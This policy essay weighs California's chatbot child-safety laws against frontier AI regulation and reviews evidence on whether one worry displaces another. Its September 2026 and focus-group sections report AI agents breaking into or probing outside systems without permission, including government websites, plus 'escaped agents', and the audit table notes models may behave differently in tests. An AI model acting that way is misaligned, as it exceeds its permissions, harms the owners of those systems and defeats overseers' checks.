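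### Auditors for children and for everything else

The day before signing Adam's Law, Newsom signed two bills that apply to AI in general. AB 1405, also by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system for organizations with proven expertise to assess the safety of AI models. These organizations must use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office.

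Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 passed. If AB 1405 had failed, Adam's Law would have set its own detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Because it passed, most of those rules drop out, since AB 1405's auditor registry has its own standards. The two laws therefore support each other. Adam's Law guarantees work for registered auditors in children's safety, and AB 1405, a general law, addresses the complaint that nobody knew who was qualified to do that work.

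In July 2026 the committee noted that California had never enacted an audit requirement for AI. The one in Adam's Law is probably the first. Until 2032 it applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as for SB 53's stricter disclosures. This probably exempts most services built purely for companionship, where emotional dependence may be strongest, but outside auditors will examine some of the companies that build frontier models. They will check protections for children, and the law gives them access only to the documents they need for that.

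### Five measures against four risks

The table takes five measures from these laws and shows which harms each could reduce.

| Measure | Harm to minors | Manipulation of adults | Weapons misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance (SB 1119) | Yes: it decides who gets the protections | No: adults lose the protections once a company knows their age | No: an adult can ask for the same help | No: the model itself doesn't change |
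| Crisis protocol (SB 243, SB 1119) | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | Slightly: it helps adults in crisis but doesn't limit flattery | No: it applies only to self-harm | No: it deals with a user's distress, not a model's goals |
| Outside audit (SB 1119, SB 813) | Yes: large companies must have one | Only if a company volunteers | Only if a company volunteers | Only if a company volunteers, and a model may behave differently in tests |
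| Incident reporting (SB 53, SB 1119) | Yes: reports can reveal a pattern that one family can't see | Partly: any consumer will be able to complain about a companion chatbot | Yes: a near miss can prompt a warning | Yes, if people notice the incident in time |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Little: SB 53 is about large-scale dangers | Little, for the same reason | Yes: employees may know of test results that outsiders never see | Yes: employees see how models behave before release |

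California's method of age assurance intrudes fairly little on privacy. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device then gives apps an age bracket without identifying the child. Ambrose, who opposes checking every user's age, recommends a similar signal. This approach works only if parents set it up and children don't have another device.

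Legislators decide which harms audits and incident reports cover. Adam's Law lists harms to children, and legislators could add others later without having to create a system of AI auditing from scratch. An auditor could use the same access to check for self-harm advice, help with weapons or attempts to evade monitoring, although the tests would require different experts.

### One set of rules or many

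Newsom vetoed a version of AB 1064 that Weiss, of Common Sense Media, called "watered-down." Weiss preferred the original bill, which included safety audits for AI products. He also told Transformer that age assurance is the "linchpin" of most rules about children, so he doesn't see narrow and general measures as alternatives.

Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, favors regulating companies' product design process over regulating particular harms, because it can address risks nobody has thought of yet. She also thinks adults are just as vulnerable as children to flattery and persuasion. California rejected that view when it limited its ban on excessive flattery to children. Legislators can restrict how a product treats a 15-year-old more easily than how it treats a consenting adult, but the families of adults who have sued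 OpenAI would have reason to object to leaving adults out.

Brundage would start with federal transparency and audit rules for frontier companies and address particular risks, including those to children, within that system. California did the reverse, making audits mandatory for one group of users and voluntary for everything else. Brundage's order is tidier and would avoid sending two sets of auditors into the same company, but Congress has not passed such a law, and a state that waited for it would have had no audits.

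The value of rules aimed at one kind of harm also depends on whether legislators pick the right harm. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues describe how a British team asked people aged 16 to 24 to help assess the risks of AI for adolescents. The participants thought romance with a chatbot could be harmful but was unlikely to happen to them or their friends. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that sound expert and losing skills through habitual use. An advisory group can't speak for all teenagers, and chatbot romance could do serious harm even if it is rare.

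Many participants also said they turn to AI because it feels safer than talking to a parent, teacher or doctor. Adam's Law covers emotional reliance. But if a child seems to be in imminent danger, a company may notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk. Notifying a parent could save a life, but it could also lead some teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot or to use one with no such rule. Researchers should check for this once the law is in force.

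### Do companies prefer narrow measures?

Google's lobbying on state chatbot bills partly bears out Leicht's prediction that AI companies would favor narrow child-safety rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon passed in March 2026. All six closely resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies in three ways:

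- Five of them exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused Google and Meta.
- They limited users' right to sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. In Arizona, for instance, the rules applied only to minors with an account.

Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination, but Transformer did not establish who wrote it, and Google didn't respond to its questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He also defended the third change, saying a company can't be sure a user is a minor without collecting more personal information.

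Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who wanted a stronger bill in Hawaii, feared that legislators would pass such a law and believe they had "fixed the problem." Leicht shares this worry. But these bills were weak because of their exemptions and limits on enforcement, which could make a general bill useless too. A narrow bill could protect children well if it avoided them.

The prediction is less accurate for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that requires outside audits of frontier developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. Even OpenAI's ballot proposal on children included audits.

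In July Google proposed a body to regulate frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-run organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the proposal on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Existing law would cover less capable systems. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* limits its section on minors to measures such as interaction guidelines, a ban on game-like rewards and protocols for questions about self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google is using this division to try to influence which harms lawmakers consider important enough for a new institution.

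So Google seems to want a general system for frontier AI and narrow rules for children. The split is partly reasonable, since a chatbot that flirts with a teenager and a model that helps make a pathogen need different tests. It would also let Google limit its liability for harms that are already leading to lawsuits. Leicht was right about that motive. But he expected companies to use child safety to avoid frontier regulation, and several now ask for frontier regulation.

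The trade associations' positions fit his prediction a little better. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed SB 813 but opposed Adam's Law only "unless amended," even though Adam's Law was mandatory and SB 813 was voluntary. The groups may simply have found it embarrassing to oppose a children's bill outright.

Leicht tentatively preferred that legislators set safety goals and license private organizations to check that companies meet them. SB 813 resembles this, except that participation is voluntary for companies.

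### New York, Illinois and the other states

Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had frontier AI laws by August 2026, compared with nearly 100 state chatbot bills. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is largely modeled on California's SB 53 but includes the annual audits that California dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that these audits begin in 2028. Auditors get whatever materials they need, and developers must publish a summary of the findings. The audits check whether a developer has complied with the law and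 followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The gap between 100 bills and three laws doesn't establish crowding out, because most bills never become law and the two numbers aren't comparable. A frontier law in one large state also influences how a developer handles a model everywhere, so Idaho gains little by passing another, but its legislators do have constituents whose children use chatbots. Ambrose lists eight other states with measures similar to SB 243's crisis protocol, including Oregon, Georgia, Washington and New York.

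New York legislators also passed a chatbot bill in 2026 that builds on the language of AB 1064. If chatbots crowded out frontier AI, states that acted on chatbots should have been less likely to act on frontier AI, yet California and New York acted on both. This is weak evidence too, because both states have large, well-staffed legislatures with Democratic majorities that pass many technology laws. A small legislature with short sessions would be a better test.

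### The same people behind both kinds of bill

In California, many of the same people worked on both chatbot and frontier AI legislation. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064 and AB 1405 and helped write Adam's Law. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and McNerney, who wrote SB 813, voted for Adam's Law in committee, according to the California Senate's *SB 1119* (2026). Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Transparency Coalition.AI supported both Adam's Law and SB 813. Encode, which works on frontier risks, supported Adam's Law and said it would support SB 813 if the bill changed how the state would appoint members of a planned commission.

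This rules out the idea that the two causes draw on separate groups competing for the same legislators. It can't show that concern for children produced the general laws, because people who want more AI regulation would probably support both anyway. No senator voted against Adam's Law, but seven voted against SB 813, which suggests that the popularity of the children's bill only partly carried over.

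The general laws also originated separately. SB 53 followed Wiener's earlier, vetoed bill, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in 2025, well before Adam's Law. McNerney credited SB 813 to a recommendation from the governor's panel of AI experts. When Newsom signed it, McNerney spoke about the threat from powerful AI agents and did not mention children. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of argument over loss of control, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Those events may have made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 813, but legislators had already passed the bill by the end of August.

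If California lost a frontier safety measure because of its work on the children's bill, the best candidate is a mandatory audit, which the state still doesn't require. In 2026 Illinois legislators made audits of frontier developers mandatory with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a similar bill might have passed in California. Wicks said she and her colleagues had negotiated Adam's Law "for months," while the same committee and trade associations were also dealing with SB 813. They could have spent some of that time on frontier audits. But the committee's history of SB 813 doesn't mention anyone giving up a mandatory version to save the children's bill, and McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had presented the standards as voluntary when they announced their partnership.

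## Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

In California, many of the same legislators worked on both children's chatbots and frontier AI, and neither subject clearly suffered. But they were specialists. Voters, editors and most members of Congress think much less about AI, so alarm over children might leave them less concerned about anything else.

Worry is one of several things that could run short. A parent who has read about Adam Raine might have less fear left for AI agents that escape human control. Attention, meaning what people read, discuss and post about, could also be limited, since a front page can lead with only one story. Institutions have limited hearing days and staff hours. Voters could worry equally about both dangers while a Senate committee had time for only one, so an experiment on worry can't show what the committee would do.

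### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, as critics of AI safety often complain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, which recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

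One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

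The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
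| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, while concern about present harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a small rise. The two results average about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction was slight.

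However, participants rated each danger separately and never had to choose between them. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten and still vote for a candidate who promises to deal with only one. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas the chatbot lawsuits have been in the news for two years.

### Does the effect run the other way?

Alarm about children raises the reverse question of whether hearing about a present harm makes people care less about catastrophe. We can't assume the results above also hold in this direction, because participants already thought catastrophe less likely than present harms, and a weak worry may be easier to displace than a strong one.

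No published experiment seems to address this question. Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could partly answer it, because the people who read about present harms also rated catastrophic ones. The text of their article doesn't estimate how the reading affected those ratings, but they have posted the data publicly. The data don't cover children, since the study was about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

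The closest evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a message-testing firm's summary of American focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants heard a script that began with current problems, including harm to children, lost jobs and data centers, then moved to catastrophe. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

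Between the rounds, the full story of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came out. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with the story of the escaped agents, and participants who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering began to take it seriously. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The second script worked even though people had already heard about children and jobs, which suggests those topics hadn't used up their concern. But present harms alone don't seem to have made catastrophe believable to conservatives, because the first script failed with them. An example of the danger itself seems to have persuaded them. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small, the firm changed other parts of the script, and no group heard about catastrophe without hearing about present harms first.

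Participants in the first round supported six measures, including federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This result may matter more for policy, because campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction to win support for general measures. But Engagious doesn't report asking anyone to choose between these measures and an age check, a choice that a legislator with limited time may have to make.

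### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have studied displacement for much longer. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry," so that worrying more about one threat leaves them less worried about others. The idea gained support after the 2008 recession, when Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh each found signs that economic trouble had reduced concern about climate change.

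COVID-19 provided a much harder test. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was hardly changed. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family," fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked about the future of the world, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

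Attention was a different matter. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent of all tweets located in Britain to 0.064 percent. A flood of new tweets about the virus would lower that share even if people wrote about climate as often as before, but not by nearly this much. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total, so simply adding them would have reduced the climate share to:

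0.145 × (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.143 percent

Even if tweets about the pandemic were ten times as common as tweets containing that one word, the share would have fallen only to about 0.12 percent. So people probably wrote less about climate. Lockdown had also stopped the marches that gave them something to write about.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. In an earlier poster on the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues described about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and concluded that "worry begets worry."

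The supplementary tables to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* include results from a survey of about 5,000 Americans. After adjustment for party, ideology and other differences, people who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were about half a point more worried about climate change, but hardly any more worried about illegal immigration. This helps to answer the objection that anxious people worry about everything, because general anxiety alone can't explain why some worries go together and others don't.

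The effect on attention also depended on the subject. When COVID-19 took up more of the news and social media, climate change and terrorism got less attention, but the economy and unemployment got more. The virus was destroying jobs, so stories about it were often also about the economy. Attention to chatbots and children could likewise increase or reduce attention to the less visible risks of AI, depending on whether reporters see a connection. An article about why ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations leads naturally to the reliability of AI agents, but an article about parental controls doesn't.

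The comparison with climate change may understate how easily one worry displaces another. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Few people have worried about loss of control over AI for that long. The climate research is also less settled than these two studies imply. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress and sleep in young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts.

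### Zero-sum agendas

In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of the public agenda, which holds that people can keep only a few issues in mind, so one issue gains attention only when others lose it. Zhu tested the theory on the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit, which competed for Americans' attention in 1990 and 1991.

The usual way of measuring the public agenda makes the displacement theory partly true by definition. Pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem, and if each person names one, the shares have to add up to 100 percent. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rate each worry separately, so every worry could rise at once. Both methods are reasonable, but only the pollsters' question makes people choose between worries, as an editor does when filling a front page.

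Even on a zero-sum agenda, growing attention to chatbots could displace attention to inflation or immigration rather than to frontier AI. But a newspaper with one AI reporter has to choose between covering a chatbot lawsuit and covering a new model's safety tests. Counting the AI articles in a few newspapers before and after August 2025 would show which kind of competition is more common.

### Why worries about AI might reinforce each other

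Learning that a technology is dangerous in one way rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. A parent who hears that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager bad advice has reason to doubt the company's other assurances, and may also start to support general measures such as outside audits.

Governments have often considered several AI risks together. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered fraud, bias, privacy and jobs as well as tests of the most powerful models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported. It cites Governor Newsom's work on present-day AI problems and a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public had not ignored current harms as interest in extinction risk grew. Like the headline experiments, this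 evidence is about whether alarm over future risks crowds out attention to present harms.

One objection is that experiments and polls mostly involve people who have given AI little thought. Campaigners who have spent years on one danger sometimes openly dismiss the others, and they have more influence over what goes into a bill than survey participants do.

Exaggerating one worry can also undermine others. If a campaign warns about six dangers and overstates one, a company can rebut that one and ignore the rest. Someone who has seen a weak claim about chatbots ruining a generation's mental health may be slower to believe a good argument about sabotage by AI agents.

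A person who thinks the main problem with AI is how it treats teenagers may be happy for companies to build much more powerful models once chatbots pass a test of how they treat teenagers. If loss of control is the greater danger, that remedy does nothing to reduce it, even though the person's worry was real. Worry about the two risks can rise together and still lead to different demands. Surveys that measure only how worried people are will miss this difference.

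### Winning support through jobs and children

Some campaigners want to use popular worries deliberately. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced. They propose starting with harms close to people's lives, then presenting each one as evidence that AI as a whole needs rules. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so they aren't neutral about strategy.

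In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Scores for the messages about children also varied least, so almost any wording worked. Messages about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants, so some less visible risks can still be compelling.

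This method only ranks the messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. A British trial of 3,467 adults by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, measured willingness to act instead. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. The index had no separate score for children, so the claim that messages about them would do better rests on other evidence.

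*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about one identifiable victim raised concern about AI risk slightly more than statistics did, apparently because participants found the stories more vivid.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google searches for "AI regulation," which stayed near zero until the press covered chatbot suicides in late August 2025. The timing suggests that the deaths made people interested in rules, but the searches don't show which rules they wanted.

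They acknowledge the main risk in their plan, which is that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at age limits or parental controls that calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. Opponents could also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. They respond that campaigners must keep asking for testing, audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. The advice is sensible, but a parents' group that has won a good law on chatbots has little reason to follow it.

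Attention to one AI worry sometimes spreads to another without anyone planning it. After an outcry over Grok's sexualized images in January 2026, Sky News interviewed Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, about the dangers of AI. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) attributes the invitation to the scandal. IPPR, a British think tank, also describes a single growing anti-AI coalition that includes people worried about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. But one interview is a small gain, and the coalition's members may agree on little except their dislike of AI companies.

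### September 2026 as a natural test

In late August 2026, Meta's settlement over harm to teenagers was major news. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, loss of control of AI dominated American technology policy. If alarm about children used up the attention available for technology, loss of control should have received less attention in those weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Meta settles with the states |
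| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; the next day the company discloses a fourth incident involving its model |
| 10 September | Newsom signs 13 bills on children's online safety |
| Mid-September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
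| 29 September | AI executives sign a safety accord with President Trump |

In a post that went viral, Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." During the month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. The public was already paying more attention to AI and hacking in August, so concern about agents was growing at the same time as the news about Meta.

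None of these events had much to do with children. They put loss of control on the agenda because reporters had actual incidents to describe, with named companies and systems that agents had entered. The Engagious focus groups had responded to the same kind of example a few weeks earlier. A hacked government website seems to have been enough to cause alarm, although Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics suggests that a danger without a sympathetic victim will not easily do so.

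September counts against the idea that alarm over children leaves no room for other worries, but it is weaker evidence about undramatic warnings. An agent that breaks into a government website will make the news whatever else is happening, but a worrying test result on page 80 of a system card might not. Any crowding out would probably affect such findings first. September also can't show whether attention to agents hurt children's bills, because California's legislators had passed theirs before the month began.

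Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments. The accord with Trump added internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. Companies accepted these general measures without any pressure from child-safety campaigners, but the measures are voluntary.

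The Senate's AI safety bills stalled that month even though the public was paying more attention than ever to the risk of losing control of AI. Frontier AI had plenty of attention in the Senate too, so campaigners who treat a lack of attention as the main obstacle may be working on the wrong problem.

### What polls can and can't settle

Polls provide little evidence on whether fear for children has reduced fear of losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

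Sources disagree about whether concern over loss of control has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the foundation's finding that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including the foundation's, showing concern steady at about 60 percent. Differently worded questions may explain the gap. If concern did fall, the Raine lawsuit can't have caused it, because the survey took place two months before the family sued.

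The exit poll on AI and data centers showed that AI mattered much more to American voters by the November 2026 elections. But *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) also reports a CBS exit poll in which substantial majorities opposed a data center in their own community, so many voters may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills.

Politicians are already combining the grievances. In a victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives who warn that their products could cause human extinction while building themselves bunkers. The line gave voters who resent billionaires a reason to think about extinction. But it didn't commit him to any particular law, and a senator can satisfy many of the same voters by opposing a data center.
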